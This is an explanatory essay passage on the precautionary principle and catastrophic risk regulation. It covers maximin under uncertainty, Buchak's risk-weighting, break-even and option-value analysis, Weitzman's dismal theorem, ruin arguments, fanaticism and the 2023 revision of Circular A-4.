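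Other philosophers doubt that the principle captures what people mean by precaution. Gardiner defends it partly by arguing that it matches our intuitions about the central environmental cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation together match those intuitions better. Because these practices can't be ranked from weak to strong, the paper also rejects Gardiner's attempt to place his principle in the middle of such a scale. Clarke accepts that Gardiner escapes the paralysis problem but objects that he does so by limiting the principle to the few cases that meet Rawls's conditions. Advocates of strong precaution want to apply it to far more cases.

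### Is the rule trivial?

Sunstein weighs four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty and considers the weakest to be that the rule is trivial. If a society could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, it obviously should, even without Rawls's argument. The condition that people care little about further gains seems to limit the rule to cases like this. Real precautions cost much more. Strong action on climate change could raise energy prices and increase poverty, and eliminating every worst case in a pandemic might mean keeping people at home indefinitely.

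In 2005 Sunstein answered this objection by dropping the condition about gains. He argued that maximin can make sense even when the precaution is expensive and people care a great deal about the expense. He thought that eliminating the catastrophic dangers of global warming would be well worth $2 million from every nation. Maximin would still require eliminating them if living standards had to fall by half across the world, but Sunstein doubted that this would be reasonable. Before accepting such a loss, he wanted evidence that the catastrophe had a demonstrable and not very low probability.

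That request is awkward for a rule meant to apply when nobody can state a probability, because it implies that the more a precaution costs, the more people need to know about the odds. In the 2024 essay, Sunstein no longer treats dropping the condition as the obvious answer. He says that anyone who wants to follow maximin at great cost has to drop it, but that the resulting claim is far from obviously right. He presents his own test as building on Rawls and Gardiner's idea that maximin is the best rule when little is lost by following it. This position is easier to defend than his 2005 position, but it only partly answers the objection, since the rule is still easiest to justify when following it costs little.

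### Does maximin require infinite risk aversion?

Economists raised the second objection against Rawls. Richard Musgrave argued that people may well accept a lower guaranteed minimum for a chance of larger gains, and that they would insist on maximin only if their aversion to risk were infinite. In Sunstein's example, option A offers a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 per cent chance of a terrible outcome. Option B offers a 60 per cent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 per cent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects B, which seems absurd.

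Sunstein replies that the example is unfair because it states the probabilities, while defenders of maximin recommend the rule only when none are available. He accepts that the objection can succeed under bounded uncertainty. If officials know that the chance of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, an unqualified maximin rule could still require them to eliminate the risk at great expense.

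The reply is correct about this example, but the economists could restate their objection without probabilities. Suppose that A will turn out either slightly worse than B's worst outcome or enormously better than B's best. Maximin still selects B, however large the possible gain from A. Someone could always choose B without being infinitely afraid of risk, but they would have to treat the best outcomes as irrelevant. Sunstein's own test drops this feature of maximin by taking into account what is lost by avoiding the worst case.

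The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, describes a position between expected value and maximin. The standard theory of rational choice weights the utility of each outcome (how much a person values it) by its probability. Buchak argues that a cautious person may reasonably give good outcomes less weight than their probability and bad outcomes more. In one of her examples, law school offers a 99 per cent chance of a career worth 1 unit of utility, and music school offers a 10 per cent chance of a career worth 10 units. Failing in either career is worth nothing. Squaring the probability of success is one way to represent caution:

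- weighted by probability: law 0.99 × 1 = 0.99; music 0.1 × 10 = 1.00
- weighted by the square of the probability: law 0.99² × 1 = 0.98; music 0.1² × 10 = 0.10

The standard theory narrowly favours music, while the cautious person strongly prefers law. Maximin is the extreme case of this approach, in which a person gives no weight to any improvement that is less than certain. This gives "infinite risk aversion" a precise meaning, and shows that a person can be very cautious without going that far.

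Buchak's theory also helps explain why 10,000 deaths in one accident might count for more than their expected value. If the chance of a nuclear accident is 1 in 1,000, a government that squares the probability of avoiding one gives the accident a weight of about 2 in 1,000. It would treat the nuclear station as equivalent to 20 deaths instead of 10, and so would still prefer it to coal. At the Department of Transportation's value, the stronger containment building would be worth about $270 million, which is still less than its $500 million cost. To justify the building, the government would have to weight the accident at nearly four times its probability. Whether that much caution is reasonable is open to argument, but the two sides could at least state their disagreement as a difference in the weight they give the accident.

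Catastrophes call for more caution than ordinary hazards partly because they do not average out. Buchak compares a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing with a certain $4. People may reasonably disagree about a single toss, but a long series of tosses will almost certainly average close to $5 each, so nearly everyone should take the series. A regulator who makes thousands of small decisions about chemicals can likewise safely follow expected value, but nobody gets a long series of attempts at avoiding a climate disaster.

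Buchak also gives an ethical reason for caution. She argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, such as future people, we should assume that they give bad outcomes as much weight as any reasonable person could. She concludes that present generations should accept very costly limits on human activity to reduce the risk of climate disaster, even if that risk is fairly small. Her argument works best when future people face the danger and we bear the cost. If a precaution might also leave future people much poorer or sicker, giving bad outcomes more weight does not automatically favour it.

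Buchak's approach requires probabilities, so it cannot replace maximin when there are none. But her later paper, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), argues that caution about bad outcomes is a better basis for the precautionary principle than ambiguity aversion (a dislike of not knowing the odds). If she is right, unknown probabilities matter less to the case for precaution than Sunstein and Gardiner suppose.

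### Can people always assign a probability?

Many economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that we can treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". He followed the statistician Leonard Savage, who held that probabilities are personal and that people's choices reveal them. When a resident will pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the drums at the waste site leak, she is acting as if the chance of a leak were 10 per cent. If Savage and Friedman are right, regulators always have a probability, so maximin never applies.

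Knight, Keynes and Elster argued that people can produce such numbers even when they have no basis for them. Keynes contrasted a game of roulette, where the odds are clear, with the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years. Elster imagined asking a political scientist for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The political scientist could give an answer, but nobody would act on it.

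Sunstein agrees with them. An observer could infer probabilities from how his two dogs react to cars, strangers and odd noises, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He also imagines an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions, where drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. Someone who agrees to draw has shown a willingness to bet on blue, but that choice gives no information about what is in the urn.

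This is a good answer to the claim that choices prove knowledge, but choices are still connected to probabilities, and that matters for Gardiner's example. At the Department of Transportation's value, an extra $50 compensates for about a 1 in 284,000 chance of death. If the chance of a fatal shot is higher than that, choosing B over A makes sense on ordinary expected-value grounds, and most people would assume it is higher if a stranger offered them such a deal. The example may seem to support maximin only because people tacitly assume a probability. The intuition would be much weaker if A paid $10 million.

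The alternatives to maximin have problems too. One alternative, the principle of insufficient reason, treats every possibility as equally likely when nothing is known about the odds. Sunstein considers this arbitrary. For example, if officials list the possibilities at the waste site as "harm" and "no harm", the chance of harm is one half. If they list "cancer", "birth defects" and "no harm", it becomes two thirds, although they have learned nothing new.

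Keynes described three habits that people fall back on when they cannot calculate. They assume that the future will resemble the present, trust that market prices already reflect what is coming, or copy everyone else. In Sunstein's modern examples, someone might conclude that AI is safe because earlier inventions did not cause horrific harm, judge the danger of climate change from the price of coastal property, or rely on the crowd's estimate of how likely a pandemic is. Keynes thought all such methods were liable to collapse because they work only while nothing unexpected happens.

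### How rare is uncertainty?

The objection that Sunstein takes most seriously is that Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually find some relevant frequencies, or at least a range, such as a chance of catastrophe above 2 per cent and below 30 per cent. Clarke similarly argues that pure risk is as rare as pure uncertainty. Generals know that a war can go wrong in many ways they cannot foresee, but they have rational grounds for thinking some strategies more likely to succeed than others. Insurers price car policies from good statistics, even though every journey involves some unknowns.

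Sunstein largely concedes the objection but replies that we face some of these exotic cases now. Maximin therefore applies to few cases, and people may disagree about which ones. In 2005, Sunstein suspected that a true climate catastrophe was unlikely and that experts could assign it some probability, but he still said that his principle plausibly covered global warming.

Farber explains why uncertainty may be more common than this exchange suggests, at least about the outcomes that matter most. In many complex systems, changes reinforce one another, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and a small increase in volume can produce a shriek. Such systems tend to have fat tails, which means that extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve. These outcomes are still rare, so past data contain few of them and their probability is very hard to estimate. Officials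 may therefore know a great deal about ordinary outcomes and almost nothing about the probability of the worst one. Sunstein's rule can still apply in such cases, because it requires ignorance only of the probability that would decide the question.

### How bad is the worst case, and what does avoiding it cost?

Sunstein proposes that whether to follow maximin should depend largely on how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and on what is lost by avoiding it. He illustrates this with a choice between two options whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. The first has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and the second has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is less bad. Maximin is a poor guide if 15 is much better than 10 and the difference between −5 and −6 matters little, but it is much more attractive if that difference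 is a matter of life and death.

Answering these questions requires cardinal values, which measure how much better or worse one outcome is than another. Maximin requires only a ranking, such as knowing that −6 is below −5. Officials can apply the test without probabilities, but they must compare very different kinds of harm. Sunstein admits that this may be impossible in some cases, such as comparing catastrophic loss from a pandemic with the loss from enormous spending to control it.

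Choosing by the worst case can be unreasonable when the possible benefit of another option is large enough. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a new technology would produce somewhere between a net loss of $10 million a year and a net gain of $2 billion. Officials following maximin would ban the technology. But if society can easily absorb a loss of $10 million, officials applying the test would allow it. Sunstein says officials might then reasonably follow maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

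He also describes a society that faces ten, twenty or a thousand potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and an equal number of lesser hazards, some of them extremely bad, with probabilities between 1 and 90 per cent. The society can eliminate any hazard, but only at a high price. Under maximin, it spends its money on the potential catastrophes, and eliminating even one might leave nothing for an extremely bad hazard with a 90 per cent chance of occurring. The rule may not even justify a partial effort. If twenty hazards could each kill everyone and the budget covers only ten, spending it leaves the worst case unchanged.

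Sunstein finds indirect support for his approach in experiments on how people would distribute income and goods. Most participants preferred the highest average that kept everyone above a decent minimum. They rejected both maximising the average regardless of who lost out and giving absolute priority to the worst off. The experiments were about fairness rather than precautions, so they are weak evidence for a rule about catastrophes, but they do suggest that people can care a great deal about avoiding very bad outcomes without ignoring everything else.

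### Does the test still differ from cost-benefit analysis?

Farber's proposal helps to show what the two-question test leaves unstated. His "α-precautionary principle" combines the best and worst cases that are plausible enough to consider:

value of an option = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

The decision-maker chooses α, a number between 0 and 1 that measures pessimism. If α is 1, only the worst case counts and the rule becomes maximin. In Farber's example, one model predicts an expected harm of $1 billion from a decision and another predicts $10 billion, with no way to tell which is right. Someone who sets α at 0.7 would treat the harm as $7.3 billion. Farber believes the rule supports strong precautions against climate change but weaker ones against nanotechnology.

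The table applies this formula to Sunstein's examples. The second row uses −60 instead of −6, on the assumption that this outcome involves deaths. The last two rows adapt a case in which a technology could cost society up to $900 billion and bring benefits of $900 billion, or perhaps $2 trillion. The cautious option is better when the weight on the worst case is above the value in the last column.

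| Example | Cautious option: worst, best | Bold option: worst, best | Weight needed for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract choice | −5, 10 | −6, 15 | 83% |
| Same choice, with deaths in the worst case | −5, 10 | −60, 15 | 8% |
| New technology with a small downside ($ million a year) | 0, 0 | −10, 2,000 | 99.5% |
| Equal catastrophe and miracle ($ billion) | 0, 0 | −900, 900 | 50% |
| Catastrophe and larger miracle ($ billion) | 0, 0 | −900, 2,000 | 69% |

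The technology with a small downside is an easy case, because only someone who almost entirely ignored its benefits would ban it. The cases in the last two rows are hard, because reasonable people could choose weights above or below the threshold for a ban. Someone who puts a weight of 60 per cent on the worst case would ban the technology if it offered $900 billion and allow it if it offered $2 trillion.

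Sunstein calls his test a rough cost-benefit analysis of whether to follow maximin. The test uses no probabilities, but it is closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis than that suggests. If each option has only the two outcomes shown, and both options would turn out badly in the same circumstances, the weights in the table are also the probabilities at which an expected-value calculation would switch from the bold option to the cautious one. When the required weight is very high or very low, people who disagree about the odds can still agree on what to do. Cost-benefit analysts use the same reasoning in break-even analysis. The test gives clear advice mainly where cost-benefit analysis would give the same advice under almost any plausible probability.

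The main remaining difference is how the number is justified. A probability should change with the evidence, and two officials with the same evidence should be able to discuss why their probabilities differ. The degree of pessimism, α, is partly a matter of values. Farber regards this as an advantage, because elected officials can choose α openly instead of leaving experts to hide a value judgement inside a technical model. But officials might choose whichever α produces the answer they already wanted. Farber suggests that a central oversight agency publish benchmark values, which would make this harder.

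Sunstein concludes that no simple rule will do when both the catastrophe and the benefits could be enormous, and that officials must then use their judgement. A note at the start of the essay describes its closing paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists. He still ends by leaning towards caution, writing that if strong protective measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability turn out to be excessive, "well, so be it". But he warns in the same essay that precautions may prevent a miracle or create a catastrophe of their own, and excess is much harder to accept in those cases than when it costs only money.

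## Can cost-benefit analysis handle catastrophic and irreversible harm?

Cost-benefit analysis needs less information than its critics often suppose. An analyst who cannot state the probability of a disaster can sometimes still show that a precaution is worth its cost. An analyst can also estimate the value of waiting to learn more before taking an irreversible step. These techniques work well for large but limited harms, but less well when the worst case is the collapse of civilisation, because a tiny change in its assumed probability can then reverse the result.

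### What break-even analysis can settle

Sunstein gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that would cost $100 million and bring benefits of $150 million to $5 billion. Analysts cannot say where in that range the benefits will fall, but they don't need to, because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. The same reasoning can argue against a precaution. If a new technology would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of $600 million to $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake.

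Break-even analysis can also help when the cost falls inside the range. Suppose the cybersecurity rule would cost $1 billion, and its benefits would be either $150 million or $5 billion. It would break even if the chance of the larger benefit were about 17.5 per cent:

(0.175 × $5 billion) + (0.825 × $150 million) ≈ $1 billion

Officials still have to judge whether the true chance is above or below 17.5 per cent, but that is easier than estimating it exactly. Someone who puts it at 30 per cent and someone who puts it at 60 per cent can agree to adopt the rule.

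The technique becomes less useful as the possible disaster gets bigger. Suppose a $100 million safety measure would make an accident that kills 10,000 people less likely. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, those deaths are a loss of $142 billion, so the measure is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of the accident by at least 1 in 1,420. Engineers with good records of near misses may be able to judge that. If the accident could kill 100 million people, the break-even point falls to about 1 in 14 million. Hardly anyone could say whether a measure cuts the chance of an unprecedented disaster by that much.

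It also fails when both sides of the comparison are unknown, as in Sunstein's example of a technology that might bring either a $900 billion catastrophe or an equally large miracle. An analyst can still calculate how likely the catastrophe would have to be to justify a ban, but officials cannot tell whether it is that likely.

### Paying to keep a choice open

When information is poor, it may be best to wait for more. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* showed that analysts who ignore what people may learn later will approve too many irreversible projects. Such analysts leave out what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known when one of the choices cannot be undone.

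Suppose a government could drain a wetland and gain $10 million worth of crops in each of the next two decades, but nobody could restore the wetland afterwards. If left alone, the wetland has a 40 per cent chance of preventing $40 million of flood damage in the second decade, and hydrologists will know by the end of the first whether it would.

| Plan | First decade ($ million) | Second decade, expected ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
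|---|---|---|---|
| Drain it now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Keep it for good | 0 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 | 16 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | (0.4 × 40) + (0.6 × 10) = 22 | 22 |

An analyst who compared only the first two plans would drain the wetland. Waiting is better than either, because the government can keep the wetland if it turns out to be useful and drain it if it does not. Being able to respond to the hydrologists' findings adds $6 million to the value of leaving the wetland alone for now. This result does not assume that the government dislikes risk, since the table uses only expected values.

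The result depends on the government learning something. If the hydrologists will know no more in ten years than they do today, waiting is worth only $16 million and the government should drain the wetland at once. It also depends on the loss being permanent. If engineers could restore the wetland for free, the government should grow crops for a decade and then decide, for an expected total of $32 million.

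In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein based a rule on this reasoning, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Regulators who face an irreversible loss, and are unsure how likely it is or when it might happen, should be willing to pay the option value to keep their flexibility. Unlike a ban on irreversible harm, the rule limits how much they should give up to avoid the loss. In the wetland example, the government should wait only if the crops it would give up in the first decade are worth less than $12 million.

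Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. An afternoon spent playing tennis cannot be recovered, but nobody would pay much to avoid losing it. The principle makes sense if "irreversible" refers to losses that are both large and permanent, or that destroy something with no good substitute.

Precautions can be irreversible too. Suppose a factory could install permanent filters for $12 million. There is a 40 per cent chance that its pollution will cause $40 million of harm in the second decade, and scientists will know by then whether it is harmful. Installing the filters now has an expected net benefit of (0.4 × $40 million) − $12 million = $4 million. Waiting, and installing them only if the pollution proves harmful, has an expected net benefit of 0.4 × ($40 million − $12 million) = $11.2 million. Here, option value favours delaying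 the precaution. But if the pollution would also cause expected damage of more than $7.2 million in the first decade, the difference between the two net benefits, the factory should install the filters immediately.

Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, and a country that closes a coal plant early cannot recover what it spent on building it. The economist Robert Pindyck, in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), describes these as opposing effects, one favouring early action and the other delay. Even a precaution that looks easy to reverse may cause permanent losses. A government can lift a ban on golden rice, but doing so does not undo the harm to children who went without vitamin A while the ban was in force. The option argument therefore supports whichever step leaves more room to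 respond to new information, which may not be the one people call precautionary.

### Can an expected loss be infinite?

All the calculations so far assume that the expected loss is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman questioned this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The assumption may not hold if we combine a fat-tailed probability distribution with the ordinary assumption that an extra dollar matters more to people when they are poor.

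*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, shows how badly a bell curve can underestimate extremes. Between 1871 and 2021, the biggest monthly rise in American share prices was 50.3 per cent and the biggest monthly fall was 26.4 per cent. If prices had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the biggest monthly changes would have been a rise of about 16 per cent and a fall of about 15 per cent.

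Existing evidence does not show whether the probability distribution for climate warming is a bell curve or has a fat tail. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) puts a 90 per cent probability on warming of between two and five degrees if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles, which leaves about a 5 per cent chance of more than five degrees. If the distribution is a bell curve, Phillips-Robins explains, warming of much more than six degrees is very unlikely. If it has a fat tail, there is a better than 1 per cent chance of warming above ten degrees.

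Weitzman asked how much people today should give up to provide one more dollar, for certain, to people in the future. In a standard economic model the answer is:

value of a future dollar = β × E[C^(−η)]

Here C is future consumption as a fraction of today's, β is a discount for time, and E is the expected value. The number η measures how quickly an extra dollar gains value as people become poorer. If η is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. According to Weitzman's "dismal theorem", this expected value is infinite if the probability distribution of consumption has a fat enough tail at very low levels.

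A simple example shows how that can happen. Ignore the discount for time, set η at 2, and suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that consumption will fall to half of today's level. Suppose also that each further halving is half as likely as the one before. The contributions of these disasters to the value of a future dollar are:

- consumption falls to 1/2: 0.01 × 4 = 0.04
- consumption falls to 1/4: 0.005 × 16 = 0.08
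- consumption falls to 1/8: 0.0025 × 64 = 0.16

Each disaster is less likely than the one before but contributes twice as much to the sum, so the sum grows without limit. If each further halving were only a tenth as likely as the one before, the contributions would shrink and all the disasters together would add less than 0.07. With η at 2, the total is finite only if each halving is less than a quarter as likely as the last. Nobody has data on events that cut the world's consumption to an eighth of its present level, so nobody can check whether the probabilities fall that fast.

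Taken literally, an infinite value means that society should spend almost its whole income on preventing the catastrophe. William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay any amount to remove even the smallest chance of losing everything. But research on the value of a statistical life shows that people accept small risks of death for modest sums.

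Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. Human extinction would be a finite loss, however large, so an analyst can reasonably stop the sum somewhere, but the answer then depends on where. If the worst possible disaster in the example leaves people with an eighth of today's consumption, a guaranteed future dollar is worth about $1.26 today. If it leaves them with about a thousandth, which is ten halvings, that dollar is worth about $42. Weitzman recognised that some limit was needed. He thought the real difficulty was that the result is so sensitive to the limit, and Nordhaus's reply doesn't remove that difficulty.

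The two economists disagreed more about method than about policy. Nordhaus also favours paying extra to avoid climate catastrophes. In a passage quoted in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022), he compares carbon emissions to spinning a roulette wheel and recommends an insurance premium that would cover even tipping points "that are not yet discovered". Farber notes that the hard part is deciding how large the premium should be.

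### Repeated exposure to ruin

Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle* that averages are a bad guide to what they call ruin, a loss so complete that nobody can recover from it. Averages work well for someone who can absorb a loss and try again, as an insurance company can. But a society that repeatedly accepts a small chance of ruin will eventually be ruined, even if each decision looks sensible by itself.

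If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)^n. Suppose a society repeatedly adopts technologies that each have a 99.9 per cent chance of making it 1 per cent richer and a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying everything it has. Each technology raises expected wealth by about 0.9 per cent, so an analyst who looked only at expected wealth would approve every one.

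| Technologies adopted | Chance of survival | Expected wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | About 7,700 times |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | About 27 billion billion times |

After 5,000 technologies, the society has almost certainly perished. Its expected wealth is enormous only because there is a tiny chance that it survives and becomes extremely rich.

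Many of these technologies would fail a cost-benefit analysis that included the society's future. The analyst in the example counted ruin as the loss of what the society owned at the time, but ruin would also end everything the society could have enjoyed later. If that future is worth 20 times present wealth, a 0.1 per cent chance of losing it is an expected loss of 2 per cent of present wealth, which is twice the gain from each technology. The calculation is therefore a good objection to analyses that leave out the future, but not to expected value in general.

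A second reply is that the argument would forbid too much. Any chance of ruin, however small, approaches certainty over enough exposures. If that were sufficient reason to forbid a technology, it would rule out even one with a 1 in 1 trillion chance of causing ruin, and probably everything else. Yet a society that took that risk every year for a million years would have a 99.9999 per cent chance of surviving. Refusing a technology can also leave a society exposed, year after year, to pandemics or asteroids that the technology might have stopped.

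The formula also assumes that the risk never changes. If people learn from each exposure and halve the risk every time, starting from 1 in 1,000, the chance of ruin never rises above about 0.2 per cent, no matter how many technologies they adopt. Halving the risk every time is optimistic, but the example shows that the long-run chance of ruin depends heavily on whether safety improves.

Taleb and colleagues avoid part of this objection by limiting their principle to harms that could spread worldwide and be irreversible. They do not apply it to limited use of nuclear power, because an accident does mostly local damage. They do apply it to genetically modified crops, which could spread and affect ecosystems everywhere. This limit keeps the principle from forbidding ordinary activities such as crossing the road. But applying it still requires a standard for deciding which stories of worldwide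 ruin are credible. Sunstein thinks the crops are one of the examples that now look badly out of date.

The argument is more convincing as advice to assess risks together. A regulator who accepts an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin from each of 1,000 technologies has accepted a 63 per cent chance of ruin overall, although no single approval looks reckless. An analyst can show this by assessing the whole series of decisions, which requires no special principle.

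### When a tiny probability decides everything

Relying on expected value causes problems even with a single exposure and a finite loss. Phillips-Robins imagines a policymaker who can fund either an air pollution programme that is highly likely to save a few thousand lives or research that has a very small chance of preventing human extinction. If extinction is bad enough, almost any chance of preventing it gives the research the higher expected value, a result philosophers call fanaticism.

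The more an analyst values avoiding extinction, the less the research has to reduce the chance of it to match the pollution programme. Suppose the pollution programme would save 3,000 lives, worth $42.6 billion at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million each. The legal scholar Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of the cost of extinction is $600 trillion, so the research would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 14,000 to be as good. If the analyst instead values each of the 8 billion people alive at $14.2 million, a cut of 1 in 2.7 million is enough. If the analyst counts lives instead of dollars and adds 100 trillion future people, 1 in 33 billion is enough. No evidence could show whether a research programme reduces the chance of extinction by such a small amount.

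The same arithmetic can justify stopping almost anything. Posner discusses particle accelerators, which some scientists thought had an extremely small chance of creating a "strangelet", a lump of quarks that could compress the Earth into a tiny, dense sphere. If that loss is valued at $600 trillion, a 1 in 10 million chance of it is an expected loss of $60 million. Someone who wanted to block a project would only need to suggest that it might end the world. This is sometimes called Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's wager, which Manson used to criticise the precautionary principle.

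Refusing to bet on tiny probabilities leads to an awkward result. Phillips-Robins compares saving one life for certain with a 99.999 per cent chance of saving a million, and the second is clearly better. It seems better again to reduce the chance of success by a thousandth of 1 per cent of its current value if the number of lives saved becomes vastly larger. After a million such steps, the chance of success is about 1 in 22,000, and further steps can make it as small as one likes. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which step was not an improvement.

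One remedy is to ignore any probability below a threshold. The US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero, and some agencies do so routinely. But many negligible risks can add up to a serious one. With a threshold of 1 in 1 million, an agency would ignore 1,000 separate hazards that each have a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a catastrophe, although together they create a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies not to dismiss a risk solely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold.

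Another remedy is to cap how bad any outcome can be. This stops the sum from growing indefinitely, but as with the dismal theorem, the choice of cap may determine the answer. With a very low cap, an analyst would also treat the death of everyone as hardly worse than the death of most people.

The most useful remedy is to distrust extravagant estimates. An analyst can combine the claim made for a programme with a prior expectation, based on what similar programmes have achieved. In a common statistical model, the combined estimate is:

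best estimate = claim × V ÷ (V + U)

V is the variance (a measure of spread) of the effects of similar programmes, and U is the variance of the error in the new claim. Suppose that the effects of similar programmes centre on zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives, so V is 10,000, and that the error in a claim is typically as large as the claim itself, because bold claims rest on more guesswork. Beyond a certain point, the best estimate then falls as the claim grows. A claim to save 100 lives gives a best estimate of 50, a claim to save 1,000 gives 9.9, and a claim to save a million gives 0.01.

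This discount works well against invented threats, but it needs a relevant record. A history of ordinary safety programmes may be a poor guide to a new technology, and no society could have a record of past extinctions. The discount is also much weaker if the record has a fat tail, as it does for pandemics, where a few outbreaks cause most of the deaths. Phillips-Robins accepts that some long shots are worth taking, and recommends that agencies support any calculation driven by a tiny probability with a plausible argument in words. For a catastrophe, such an argument might describe how the harm would happen, which step the policy would prevent, and why experts think that step is realistic.

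### Quantified analysis or precaution?

Despite these problems, Phillips-Robins argues that agencies should start with numbers instead of the precautionary principle, partly because they cannot avoid probabilities. A policymaker who declines to state the chance of a pandemic must still decide how much to spend on preventing one, and doing nothing is also a decision. To support Friedman's view that people act as if they assigned probabilities to everything, the essay uses what philosophers call a Dutch book argument. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the drums at a waste site leak, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if they do not. They pay $1.20, receive $1, and lose 20 cents whatever happens. To avoid such losses, a person must make bets consistent with a single set of probabilities.

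The argument shows why probabilities should be consistent, but not how to make them accurate. One official may think a new technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and another may say 40 per cent. Neither would be guaranteed to lose money, but they would probably regulate the technology very differently. Phillips-Robins replies that biases distort precautionary intuitions just as much as probability estimates, and that officials can improve their estimates as they learn. This is a good reason to record and revise the estimates, but a weaker reason to rely on the first ones when a mistake could be irreversible.

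Farber disagrees about how much agencies can quantify. He cites the IPCC's conclusion that it could not identify a robust range for the economic damage from climate change, because the estimates vary so widely and are so hard to compare. Farber also defends people who break the rules of consistent betting. In a classic experiment, one urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls and another holds an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn whether they need a red ball or a blue one, although the second urn cannot be less than half red and also less than half blue. That preference may be a mistake in a laboratory, but Farber argues that outside it, completely different answers from two models suggest that nobody understands the situation, and the truth may lie outside both models.

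Phillips-Robins also argues that precaution gives too little guidance. In one example, trials show that a heart drug is safe and likely to save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001 per cent chance that they missed a serious long-term danger to millions of people. Maximin would reject the drug, but its defenders do not recommend the rule when the odds are known. Pandemic planning is a better example. No affordable policy removes the worst case, so maximin cannot choose between vaccines, better ventilation and disease surveillance. An agency with a limited budget needs a numerical estimate, even a rough one, of how much each would reduce the danger per dollar.

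Farber would answer that question with scenarios and his earlier proposal for a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Phillips-Robins would use estimated probabilities and a qualitative argument. In practice the two approaches might produce similar documents, since both want agencies to describe possible catastrophes explicitly and explain how they weighed them. They differ mainly in whether the number that decides a close case reflects the evidence or the official's degree of pessimism.

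### Circular A-4

According to Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993, under an order by President Clinton. For these assessments, they follow Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published in 2003. After OMB released a draft revision in April 2023, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2023) asked it to include catastrophic and existential risks, even those far in the future, and to give more guidance on irreversible outcomes.

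The final version came out that November. Its section on uncertainty had no separate rule for catastrophes, and much of the advice that bears on them was already in the 2003 version. Both versions suggested looking for "switch points", the values at which a policy stops being worthwhile, which amounts to break-even analysis. Both also discussed the value of keeping options open and warned against relying on worst-case analyses, which do not show how likely the other outcomes are. The 2023 version also told agencies not to leave out an effect merely because it was very uncertain, but to be careful with speculative ones.

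The most important change concerned risk aversion. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) reports that OMB dropped the earlier presumption that agencies should value uncertain outcomes at their expected value. Agencies could instead estimate how large a certain loss people would accept to avoid a risk. OMB supplied a formula for this and suggested a value of 1.4 for the number that Weitzman called η. The table applies the formula to a 1 per cent chance of losing part of one's income.

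| Income lost if the disaster happens | Expected loss | Certain loss that would be equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 12.1% |
| 100% | 1% | 100% |

For severe losses, the formula justifies spending several times the expected loss on prevention, without any precautionary principle. It breaks down in the last row, as Weitzman described, because it implies that a person would give up all their income to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing it. An agency would have to choose a limit before using the formula for extinction.

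OMB also lowered the discount rate, the annual rate at which an analysis reduces the value of future costs and benefits. The 2003 circular recommended using both 3 per cent and 7 per cent, and the 2023 version set a default of 2 per cent for the first 30 years. A dollar of harm 30 years from now counts as 55 cents at 2 per cent, 41 cents at 3 per cent and 13 cents at 7 per cent. For a catastrophe several decades away, the choice of discount rate can therefore matter more than a large difference in its estimated probability.

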